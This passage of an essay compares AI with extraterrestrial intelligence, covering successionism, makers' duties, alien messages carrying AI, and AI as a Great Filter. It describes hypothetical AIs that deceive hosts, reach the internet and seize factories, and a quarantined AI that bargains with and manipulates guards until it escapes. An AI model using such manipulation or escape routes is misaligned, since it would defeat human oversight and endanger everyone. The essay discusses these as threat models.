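We are glad that our values moved away from those of the ancient Greeks, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Creatures who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that we had not interfered with the process that gave them that goal. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values if we could explain them. Aristotle defended slavery, but if the arguments against it would have changed his mind, abolition was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson cannot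 easily make this argument, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. If values are drifting towards something that would horrify us even after full reflection, that is a reason to steer them, and no reason to relax about AI.

Carlsmith admits he is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling what future people value, and he thinks people who work on aligning AI should be too. Hanson still has a fair complaint against anyone who would accept unlimited change in human values over the next thousand years but none in an AI's.

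One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson's further view that AIs would not necessarily side with each other. The reader argued that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have little else in common. An AI that tried to organize a revolt would also risk exposure every time it approached another AI. Another reader replied that if none of the AIs cared about people, the result might look much the same to us even if they did not act together. Both points would apply to aliens, who might also arrive divided.

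Thinking of a creature as kin does not make it think of us as kin. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Carlsmith still thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures. He hopes people will approach new minds, whether AIs or aliens, with some of the same care, and also remember the danger.

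### What makers owe, and what they would answer for

People might have duties towards a mind because they made it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if humans created robots with plans, desires and feelings like ours, they would owe those robots more than they owe human strangers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), he compares the relationship to the one between parents and children. The makers would have brought the robots into existence and decided what they were like, so they would be "substantially responsible for their welfare". In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein's creature likewise demands that its maker take responsibility for its welfare.

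Nobody would have this duty to an alien visitor. People would owe a conscious alien whatever they owe any stranger, which may be a lot, but they would not be to blame for its loneliness or its fear of death. Even if a conscious AI and a conscious alien had the same abilities and intentions, people would have a special obligation only to the AI, because they created it.

The duty applies only to machines that can feel, though, and nobody knows how to tell which those are. It also concerns only how humans should treat the machine. Parents owe their son a great deal, but they do not have to let him kill them, let alone the neighbours. A special duty to an AI might make it worse to create one carelessly or delete it for convenience, but it would not make humanity's replacement less of a loss.

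Makers might also be responsible for the disaster. If aliens exterminated humanity unprovoked, the victims would have done nothing wrong, but if an AI did so, some of the dead would have built it, perhaps after saying publicly how dangerous it was. In the earlier model of the AI race, each developer added one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If that catastrophe is extinction, each developer's share amounts to 83 million expected deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people. Moral philosophers mostly think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a developer who added this risk would seem more blameworthy than an official who neglected to look for alien probes.

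Only a small part of humanity would be responsible for creating a superintelligence. A few thousand people design the most advanced AI systems, and a somewhat larger number fund them or decide not to regulate them. A farmer in Chad who has never used a chatbot would be as innocent a victim of an American AI as of an alien fleet. For nearly everyone alive, a superintelligence would be somebody else's creation, so being surpassed by it would be more like being conquered by strangers than the image of parent and child suggests.

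Blame depends on what people did and what risks they knew about, not on whether they made the thing that caused the harm. If enthusiasts beamed an invitation to a nearby star against everyone else's wishes, and the aliens who came destroyed the Earth, the enthusiasts would be about as guilty as reckless AI developers. A developer whose cautious work went wrong through bad luck might deserve little blame. Because artificial minds always have makers, a disaster caused by AI will nearly always leave more people to blame than one caused by aliens, but that does not change what the victims lose.

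### Losing to aliens and losing to AI

Nate Soares thinks losing to our own creation would usually be worse than being conquered by strangers. In 2022 he considered what would happen if humanity somehow never built superintelligence, a scenario he thought unrealistic. He guessed a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would stay in control of their part of the universe. He warned that these numbers were off the cuff and might change with more thought.

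Soares's 80% chance of defeat is compatible with the tiny risks of an alien arrival this century because he was thinking about a much longer period. He reasons that if intelligent life evolves easily, expansionist civilizations will eventually occupy everything, so new species can arise only before that happens. Humans seem to have appeared fairly early in the universe, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became feasible. He takes this as weak to moderate evidence that others exist, and expects the nearest to be more than 100 million light years away. The corrected estimate for a wave of probes implies one arrival every two billion years. At that constant rate, the chance of an arrival would take about 3.2 billion years to reach 80%.

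Soares uses his guesses to argue that giving up superintelligence for ever would be a mistake, because humans without it could not compete with a civilization that had it. But he does not think anyone should hurry to build it, because he expects an AI built with present methods to kill everyone and then do something boring with the universe.

He ranks possible futures by how much they would contain of what people would value if they thought as broadly and generously as they could. A superintelligence that did what humans ideally want comes first, followed by humans without a superintelligence, then a randomly chosen alien species, and finally a misaligned AI. He guesses that the value falls by a large factor at each step.

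Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI partly because he expects evolved minds to overlap, and partly because he expects such an AI's goals to be simple and repetitive. Evolution produces creatures that want many things, such as food, company, status and play. Training that rewards a system for doing well at chosen tasks might instead produce a narrow aim that the system satisfies best by filling galaxies with copies of one tiny object. Soares does not insist on that specific outcome, but he thinks most futures shaped by a misaligned AI would be about as dull.

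He also thinks aliens are more likely than AIs to be conscious. To show that a powerful process need not be conscious, he describes a time machine that tries random actions and restarts the universe whenever they fail to produce paperclips. It would always end up producing paperclips, and would seem to defend itself against anyone who interfered, without ever having a thought. He suspects that human consciousness was something of an accident of evolution, and he puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at only 25% to 33%. But he is about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

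These are guesses about alien species nobody has seen and AIs nobody has built, so they are weak evidence. Still, Soares's view is a useful counterweight to Hanson's. Both would welcome strange successors. Soares writes that he wants our children to have values that would make him "boggle", and he hopes to meet aliens who change our ideas of what is good. But he and Hanson disagree about what an AI built today would inherit from us. If Soares is right, aliens would be more like us in the ways that matter than an AI we made.

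### What extinction would cost other civilizations

If a pandemic killed everyone, an alien civilization could eventually use the stars that humans might have settled. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then spread through space would probably keep those stars for itself. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that preventing an AI catastrophe should therefore take priority over preventing other kinds of extinction, provided that aliens would do something worthwhile with the space. The post suggests that they might, since evolution could have given them a liking for fun and learning too.

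One commenter roughly quantified this, using figures from the researcher Lukas Finnveden. If aliens would eventually take 70% of the space that humanity left empty, and would use it as well as humans would, then extinction by pandemic would lose only 30% of that space's potential value, whereas an expanding AI that produced nothing of value would lose all of it. Preventing the AI would therefore be about three times as valuable as preventing the pandemic.

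The answer changes a lot with the value of an alien future. If aliens would take a share *a* of the space, and each part they took would be worth *v* times what humans would have made of it, then

value of preventing the AI ÷ value of preventing the pandemic = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* × *v*).

With *a* at 0.7 and *v* at 1, the ratio is 3.3. If aliens would use the space half as well as humans, it falls to about 1.5. If they would use it a tenth as well, which is closer to Soares's ranking, it falls to 1.08, and the argument hardly matters. If alien rule would be worse than nothing, the ratio is below 1. The formula leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which are the same in both cases and are most people's main objection to either.

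Commenters also suggested that perhaps only some of the AIs able to end human civilization could conquer space. An AI catastrophe might instead be a gradual loss of control, with no single expansionist agent. One commenter thought nobody should be more than 90% confident about any feature of a world after such a catastrophe. An expanding AI might also trade with its neighbours or lose to them.

If aliens conquered humanity, they at least would still use the stars. On a view that counts the value of all minds equally, conquest might therefore be a smaller loss than a takeover by an AI that valued nothing we could recognize. Civilizations near that AI would also suffer from humanity's mistake in building it, since to them it would be an outside rival like any other.

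### The biological bootloader

A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts Elon Musk's tweet of 3 August 2014, in which he said he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In the full tweet, which *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) translates into Spanish, he added that this was unfortunately becoming more likely. The following year, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism".

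On 5 October 2026 Musk used the same image more cheerfully, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) calls this a new version of his old warning and reports that he was still concerned about AI safety.

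Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to mean a successor species. Musk did not quite say that, since people could send superintelligence to the stars and carry on living on Earth. But a bootloader gives up control once it has done its job, so his image at least suggests that humans would no longer be in charge.

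The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, objects that nobody has agreed to this. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion do not want a superintelligence to take over. The number is rhetorical, since some people plainly do want it, but they are surely a small minority. Torres thinks the people planning for a world run by AI have given too little thought to how everyone else would react during the handover, and suggests that their reaction could lead to war.

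Torres applies the same criticism to people who want to make AI safe first. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a plan in which humanity takes the time to solve the alignment problem, and its authors expect that people will eventually choose to hand power to trustworthy AIs. Alexander contrasts this with banning smarter-than-human AI for ever, which he says would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His view fits both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, under which humanity would lose its potential if it survived but never achieved most of what it could have. Many people would be content with a future without superintelligence, and they could fairly ask who decided that their potential required one.

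"Successionism" usually refers to the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should hand over the world to it, even if they die out as a result. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the term obscures a second group, who want humans to turn themselves into digital beings. Successionists would instead let newly built AIs displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres considers an AI built from scratch unrelated to us, but Hanson would reject the comparison with an invasive species because he counts shared culture as descent.

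Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear either way, because superior beings would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. But such beings might keep us alive anyway, as people spend a lot of money keeping giant pandas alive even though pandas are of little practical use to them. Humans have also wiped out many other species, so Torres is right that our survival would depend on the new rulers' goodwill. Whether they had that goodwill would depend on their values, which is again Carlsmith's point.

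Becoming a digital being may not keep people in control either. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone can merge with an AI, merging would only slightly narrow the gap between people and AI. He also feels that some worry would remain even if the AIs were conscious individuals who cared about art and philosophy.

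*why i am not a successionist* gives one possible reason for that worry. Its author prefers humans the way people prefer their own families, and would not let anyone kill or sterilize relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. This is a strong objection to the idea that a better successor makes extinction acceptable, but it isn't specific to AI, because it applies equally to replacement by aliens who were better than us.

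### Descent with everything else equal

Most of these arguments are about whether people would survive, whether they had agreed, and what the newcomers would value. We can test whether descent also matters by holding those three equal and changing only who made the superintelligence.

Suppose first that an intelligence with worthless goals kills everyone without their consent, and that it was either built in a laboratory or came from another star. It is hard to see how anyone would be better off for having been killed by something humans made. Some people might find that death more bitter, as a parent might if the murderer were their own child, but most of the victims would have had no connection to the laboratory.

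Even if a superintelligence had admirable goals, everyone agreed in a fair vote to put it in charge, and people went on living comfortably for as long as they liked, many would probably still prefer one built by humans to one from another planet. The AI might remember Shakespeare and the moon landings, and people could take pride in it, as Moravec hoped. But an alien that had come to love human culture on its way to Earth would carry on as much of that culture as the AI would.

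Whether our successors descend from us matters most if no humans survive. People might freely choose to have fewer and fewer children until, after many peaceful centuries, no one is left. In one version of this scenario, an AI they made carries on. In the other, friendly aliens settle the empty Earth. Under Bostrom's definition, only the second is a catastrophe, and Hanson would presumably say that our line continues only in the first.

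But suppose the aliens find the libraries, take up our music, laws and jokes, and teach them to their young. Under Hanson's broad definition of a gene, they would then be passing on our genes. An AI that had inherited none of these things would not be doing so, even if humans had built every part of it. His argument is about inheritance, which usually accompanies creation, though either can happen without the other.

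An adopted daughter can inherit her parents' language, beliefs and family shop, and few people would say that the parents had lost the shop to a stranger. A parent might still wish that a biological child had taken it over. That wish is understandable, and a person could similarly prefer being succeeded by an AI that humans had made to being succeeded by an alien that was otherwise alike. But this preference is weak compared with the wish to stay alive or to have a say in what happens.

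## What if the extraterrestrials are themselves artificial?

If an extraterrestrial civilization has built its own superintelligence, anyone who encounters that civilization may face an alien and an AI at once. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, the astronomer Seth Shostak and the philosopher Susan Schneider have argued that civilizations much older than ours are probably machine-based, or "postbiological".

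### Why older civilizations might be machines

The main argument that extraterrestrials would be artificial is that civilizations may be detectable for only a short time before they build machines more intelligent than themselves. Humans have had radio for a little over a century and may build such machines within 200 years of inventing it. If that is typical, a civilization is both biological and detectable for only about 200 years. If its machines then last a million years, someone who came across it at a random moment would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it still in its biological phase. Machines are also better suited to interstellar travel, since they can survive a journey of thousands of years without food or air.

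This reasoning assumes that superintelligence is possible, that nearly every lasting civilization builds it, and that the machines then replace or outlive their makers. Biological beings might instead stay in charge, or refuse to build such machines. The reasoning also depends on how long the machines last. If they usually perish along with their makers, the civilization ends after the 200 years, and anyone we hear from will be biological. We have no completed example of this transition, because our own has not happened yet.

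An extraterrestrial AI could be dangerous even after the civilization that built it has died out. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that such an AI could still roam the galaxy, perhaps with damaged goals that no longer serve anyone.

### Naudé's two arguments

Naudé starts from forecasts in which AI systems on Earth learn to improve themselves and become superintelligent, and within about forty years a single system makes all the most important decisions. It then spreads through the galaxy over perhaps millions of years. Naudé applies the Copernican principle, the assumption that Earth is not special, and concludes that the same has probably happened elsewhere, so any advanced civilization we meet is likely to be an AI. The principle is a reasonable guide when we know our own history, but most of the history Naudé projects onto other planets is still a prediction for Earth.

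He gives two reasons to expect such an AI to be a threat. One is the dark forest hypothesis, which he presents as a game. Earth decides whether to broadcast. An alien civilization that hears the broadcast can reply, keep quiet or attack. If it attacks, Earth loses everything and the aliens gain a little, because Earth can never threaten them. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens will therefore attack if they hear a broadcast, so Earth should stay silent.

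The payoffs guarantee this result because they give contact no value and attacking no downside. If destroying Earth were worth 1 to the aliens and talking to us were worth 2, they would reply. If they also faced Korhonen's 18.5% chance of punishment, and punishment were worth −100, attacking would be worth about −18. Naudé makes a good point that a rival with AI might go from harmless to unbeatable within decades. That gives a nervous civilization a reason to strike early, but it also makes striking riskier, because the target could become superintelligent while the weapon is on its way.

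His other reason is what he calls the galactic colonization imperative. Resources on any one planet are limited, and civilizations that expand will come to outnumber those that stay at home. Even a peaceful civilization might occupy its neighbourhood to keep a hostile one from getting there first. An alien AI might therefore take over Earth before humans can expand into space, even if it neither hates nor fears them. This argument is more convincing than the game because it holds even if only one civilization expands.

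Naudé admits that both arguments may attribute human motives to machines. An AI that did not evolve by competing for food and territory might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them. It might also learn all it wanted about distant planets through better telescopes and never need to visit.

### Whether halting AI would leave humanity defenceless

Naudé concludes that speeding up AI may be a wise precaution. He argues that an alien superintelligence may eventually wipe out humanity if we have none of our own, and that having one would give us "at least a small probability of survival".

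The word "eventually" matters because the wait could be very long. Naudé cites Robin Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If the meeting were equally likely at any time before then, the chance of it happening in a given century would be 1 in 5 million. Suppose that humanity paused AI for a century, that the pause left it defenceless during that time, and that any meeting would mean extinction. If the pause also lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by just one percentage point, that reduction would be 50,000 times the added risk from extraterrestrials.

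Hurrying to build superintelligence would also do little to help humanity compete with an extraterrestrial AI. If that AI had a head start of 100 million years, gaining a century would close a millionth of the gap. If technology has a limit that everyone eventually reaches, humans could catch up, but they could do so even after a pause. A superintelligence would also protect humanity only if it cared about humanity. A misaligned one might kill everyone, even if it could defend the solar system well.

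Naudé's argument works much better against giving up superintelligence forever, which Soares also thinks would be a mistake. Over hundreds of millions of years, humans without it could well meet extraterrestrials who have it. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a civilization that had spread through much of the galaxy might be safe from later arrivals, because it would have used up the raw materials they needed. But none of this requires anyone to act this century.

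A signal could be more urgent than a visit. Aliens might have sent one millions of years ago, and astronomers could find it tomorrow.

### A message that carries an AI

The idea of a dangerous signal is about as old as SETI. In the 1961 BBC series *A for Andromeda*, co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, scientists build a computer from instructions they receive in a signal and find that it is trying to take over. In 1988 Hans Moravec, who hoped that machines would be our descendants, described a program from space that fools its hosts, destroys them and uses their planet to send out copies of itself.

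The physicist Robert Carrigan introduced the worry to the scientific literature with *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), which proposed decontaminating signals before they reach a network. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes a later paper in which he suggested that, like Odysseus, we might have to "stuff wax in the ears of our programmers". He pointed out that even present technology can send huge amounts of data between stars cheaply, and that a message could be so large that nobody could tell what it was for.

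Carrigan thought an alien virus might infect computers directly, but programmers objected that aliens could not know how our computers work. According to the SETI League, a security expert named Leech found that, even under the most generous assumptions he could make, an alien hacker could not exploit the most common type of software flaw. This seems right. A reader of Centauri Dreams added that a signal that did work as a virus would be strong evidence of a human sender. But the sender of a Trojan horse, a program that people choose to run for its promised benefits, would not need to know anything about our machines.

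The most detailed account of how this could happen comes from Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. He describes roughly these steps:

1. The senders build a beacon that is obviously artificial, to attract astronomers' attention.
2. A weaker signal near the beacon carries a stream of data, which repeats so that receivers can correct errors.
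3. The data begin with pictures and films, from which people learn the senders' language.
4. Pictures of electronic parts appear beside symbols for them, and the senders use the symbols to describe a simple computer.
5. Next comes a program for that computer. Nobody has to build the machine, because an ordinary computer can imitate it.
6. The message includes bait, a reason to run the program.
7. The program is an AI that can improve itself. It deceives its hosts, gets onto the internet and gains control of factories.
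8. It turns the material of the solar system into a transmitter and sends the same message to others.

The steps about computers are more plausible than they sound, because a machine with only a few basic commands can run any program, though slowly, and mathematicians anywhere might discover much the same design. The bait could be a cure for every disease, power over rival nations, protection from some enemy or access to a galactic library. Turchin concedes that any of these offers could be genuine.

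If several countries had the message, each might fear that another would run the program first. They would then face much the same choice as the ten states in the earlier example, each of which could answer a signal for a reward.

Turchin also gives a reason to expect dangerous messages to outnumber friendly ones. Humans spend about a hundred-millionth of their resources on messages to aliens. An AI that existed to copy itself might spend ten million times as much, in which case a single infected civilization would send as many signals as ten million uninfected ones. Such prolific senders should be easy to notice, but astronomers have noticed none. Turchin acknowledges that if many of these messages were competing for attention, we would probably see signals from many sources.

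The method also makes sense only if travel is slow. If an AI expands in all directions at speed *v* and its signals travel at the speed of light *c*, the share of the space its signals have reached where it has not yet arrived is

1 − (*v* ÷ *c*)³.

If the AI travels at half the speed of light, that share is almost 88%, so messages would greatly extend its reach. At 99% of light speed, the share is only 3%, so the AI would gain little by sending messages ahead.

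The program's size may be another obstacle. Turchin suggests a rate of 100 bits a second, at which a gigabyte would take two and a half years to receive. A language model with a trillion parameters is about a terabyte and would take 2,500 years. A faster transmitter or a much more compact program would solve this problem, but nobody knows how small a program can be and still grow into a superintelligence. Turchin thinks the necessary conditions are unlikely to occur together and calls the risk minor, though worth guarding against because it could end in extinction.

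### Why nobody could be sure a message was safe

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers whether precautions could remove the danger. Short messages are fairly easy to handle, because people could print a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A long message would need a computer to display it. If the senders had compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it would themselves be a program, so people would have to run alien code just to read the message.

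Suppose the message contains an AI, and a cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. Somebody has to talk to it, or there would be no reason to run it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and then propose another trade. It might tell a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If news of it leaked, people might campaign for its release because it said it was in pain. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will escape eventually.

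That last step does not necessarily follow. If the chance of escape stays at 1% a year, the total reaches about even odds after 70 years. But if the guards learn from experience and halve the chance each year, the total never reaches 2%. The guards could also ask a few questions and then set off the bombs. Hippke and Learned argue convincingly that nobody could be certain a complex message was safe, but nobody can be certain that most other things people do are safe either. They seem to agree, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives.

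Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, also thinks SETI is worth the small risk and asks why anyone should worry about a hypothetical alien AI when human-built AI is a more immediate danger. He quotes the astronomer Michael Garrett, who led the recent revision of the SETI declaration, as calling the concern legitimate. Garrett suggests a friendly civilization might send a language model that could teach us about its world, but he doubts a quarantine would be completely reliable against a very advanced one.

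In January 2026 Cooper found no rules that dealt with this risk directly. Turchin would ban running any program received from space, keep the source of a signal secret and, if necessary, jam the signal with a satellite. Secrecy conflicts with the declaration adopted in June, under which researchers should inform the public once they have confirmed a detection. Publishing a message would let thousands of people run the program, and one reckless person would be enough to do so. Hiding it would leave the decision to whichever government found it, and Cooper fears that governments would hoard what they learned. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the discovery but withhold the code, though this would work only if nobody else could find the signal.

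Turchin also describes when running the program would make sense. If humanity had only a 1% chance of surviving on its own and the alien AI had a 50% chance of saving it, running the program would make survival 50 times as likely. More generally, people who care only about survival should run the program if it gives them a better chance than they have without it. Someone who puts the risk from human-made AI at 10% and ignores other dangers would have to be more than 90% sure of the senders' goodwill before running it. A message probably could not justify that much confidence, since hostile senders could write the same friendly introduction.

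### Built by humans, designed by strangers

If humanity ran an AI received in an extraterrestrial message, people would supply the computers and electricity and decide to switch it on, but the AI's abilities and goals would come from the senders. Humanity would be in a similar position to a reed warbler that hatches a cuckoo's egg in its nest and feeds the chick.

An AI that humans build from an extraterrestrial design counts as an extraterrestrial intelligence, because its design originated away from Earth. Whether it is an outside rival or a created successor is less clear, because that depends on what it means to make a mind. Humans would have made this one if making a mind means assembling it and starting it up, but not if it means determining what the mind is like. The second meaning seems closer to what people mean when they call AI our child, since printing a novel doesn't make someone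 its author.

"Misaligned" becomes ambiguous in the same way, because the AI might do exactly what its designers wanted and still destroy everyone who helped build it.

Politically, the danger would be much like that from ordinary AI. It would come from a laboratory, some people would expect to profit, and governments would worry about rivals. People could also prevent it by not running the program, an option they would not have with an approaching probe. Whoever ran the program would share the blame for the result, though they might have weaker obligations to its mind than to one whose character they had chosen. But its values would not come from human writing or training, so Barnett's reasons for expecting AI to share our concepts would not apply.

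Intermediate cases are also possible. A company might train an ordinary language model on equal parts human books and an alien encyclopedia, with human engineers choosing the training method. The resulting mind would be partly ours and partly theirs. Changing the proportions would make it more human or more alien, with no obvious point at which it stopped being human-made.

### AI as the Great Filter

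The Great Filter is whatever keeps the sky empty of space-faring civilizations. It might lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilizations like ours nearly always fail. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Nick Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the filter. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always end in existential disaster. The second condition is demanding, because if 10,000 civilizations had arisen in the galaxy and AI had destroyed 99% of them, 100 would remain, and any one of those could have spread everywhere.

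In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposed that AI meets these conditions. He expects AI to surpass its makers within decades, while settling other planets securely may take centuries. A civilization therefore faces its most dangerous technology while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might turn AI into a weapon and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might get rid of its makers with an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that civilizations send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years before such a catastrophe.

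To work out how many should be transmitting now, he uses the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions of them that acquire suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by the number of years, *L*, that a civilization transmits. Garrett puts the astronomical factors at about 0.1 in total and, optimistically, the biological and technological ones at another 0.1:

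number of civilizations = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*.

If *L* is 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two transmitting civilizations at a time, so it is no surprise that astronomers have not found another.

The calculation shows that Garrett's proposal is consistent with the silence, but so are many others. He notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude below his second 0.1. If that value were one in a million, there would be only a 10% chance of finding a transmitting civilization in the galaxy at a given time, even if each transmitted for a million years. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues more generally that an empty sky is unsurprising when researchers use the full range of plausible values instead of single guesses. The silence may therefore need no explanation involving AI.

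Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets, so that one colony could learn from another's disaster. Settlement would help against a nuclear war on Earth, but less against a superintelligence, which could probably reach Mars more easily than people could.

### The missing machines

A more serious objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) takes up Hanson's remark that such a disaster should be visible. If AIs regularly defeated their makers and then spread between the stars, we would see their work in the sky or would never have existed. Turchin and Denkenberger agree that unfriendly AI alone cannot explain why we see no sign of extraterrestrials.

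Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to exploring space and treats their absence as further evidence of a filter. But Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) observes that a surviving machine culture should show up in searches too. Garrett's proposal therefore works only if the AI dies with its makers or never spreads. A nuclear war might destroy both if it came before the machines could maintain themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that advanced AI might be unstable and shut itself down. Either could happen sometimes, but Garrett's proposal requires such an outcome in nearly every case.

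One reply is that the machines may travel at nearly the speed of light, so hardly anyone would see them before they arrived. This might explain why the sky looks empty, but not why no such machines came here long ago from the many stars that are billions of years older than the Sun.

In the newest replies, writers doubt that machines would make themselves conspicuous. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that people dream of galactic empires for irrational reasons such as prestige, and that a rational AI would not pursue them. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, answers that even a modest AI would want backups in case of disaster at home, and that sending them would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. With one launch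 a year, a civilization could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years in 10,000 years, and the last would arrive within about another 10,000 years. Ivliev expects such probes to be small and to copy themselves only under strict limits.

If he is right, the lack of vast structures around other stars is poor evidence against machine civilizations. But even quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now if anyone had sent them long ago. Ivliev concludes that no old civilization within reach ever ran its own industry in space, and he accepts Garrett's point that AI may destroy civilizations before they do. However, nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly for a dormant object of 10 kilograms, so the failure to find probes is fairly weak evidence for now.

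Some people go further and treat the silence as a reason to worry less about AI. Katja Grace argues in *sia says ai is no big threat* that if an AI from Earth is about to transform the reachable universe, we must be the first civilization in our region to get this far, since an earlier one would already have done it. The whole filter would then be behind us. She combines this with the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories on which more observers are in our situation. Suppose two theories start out equally likely. On one, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage and all fail quietly. On the other, only ours does, and it produces an expanding AI. Under the assumption, the first theory becomes 1,000 times as likely as the second.

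This would be bad news, because it replaces one disaster with another. The principle is also controversial, and Grace notes that a rival principle can give the opposite answer, depending on whether AIs count as observers. The objection to Garrett does not depend on either principle, but it shows only that expanding AI does not explain the galaxy's silence. If life is extremely rare, humanity could be alone and still have a 10% chance of destroying itself with AI.

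### Earth's AI as a danger to others

If we are the first to get this far, the artificial extraterrestrials that endanger other civilizations may come from Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI from Earth could start a wave of self-replicating probes that would harm every civilization in its path. They cite an article by Berezin, which argues that the first species to expand will destroy all the others, perhaps without meaning to, and that humanity may be that species.

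Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone on Earth in 2100 and sends out probes at half the speed of light. A civilization 1,000 light years away would see the first signs in 3100 and meet the probes in 4100. It would face what Naudé fears for us, a machine from another star with goals that no one there could understand, even though humans had known the same AI as a successor they created.

Solving alignment would not necessarily protect such neighbours. An AI that did what humans wanted might still settle every suitable planet within reach, including those where intelligent life would have evolved later. Turchin and Denkenberger also count preventing such life as a harm, and give the smaller example of wiping out Martian microbes by making Mars habitable for people. Whether an aligned AI left planets for other life would depend on whether its makers cared about that life.

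Turchin and Denkenberger also offer a selfish reason to care. Other civilizations may face the same choice and reason about it the way we do, so if our reasoning leads us to spare them, theirs may lead them to spare us. This argument works only for minds that think enough like ours, and a misaligned AI from Earth might not think that way.
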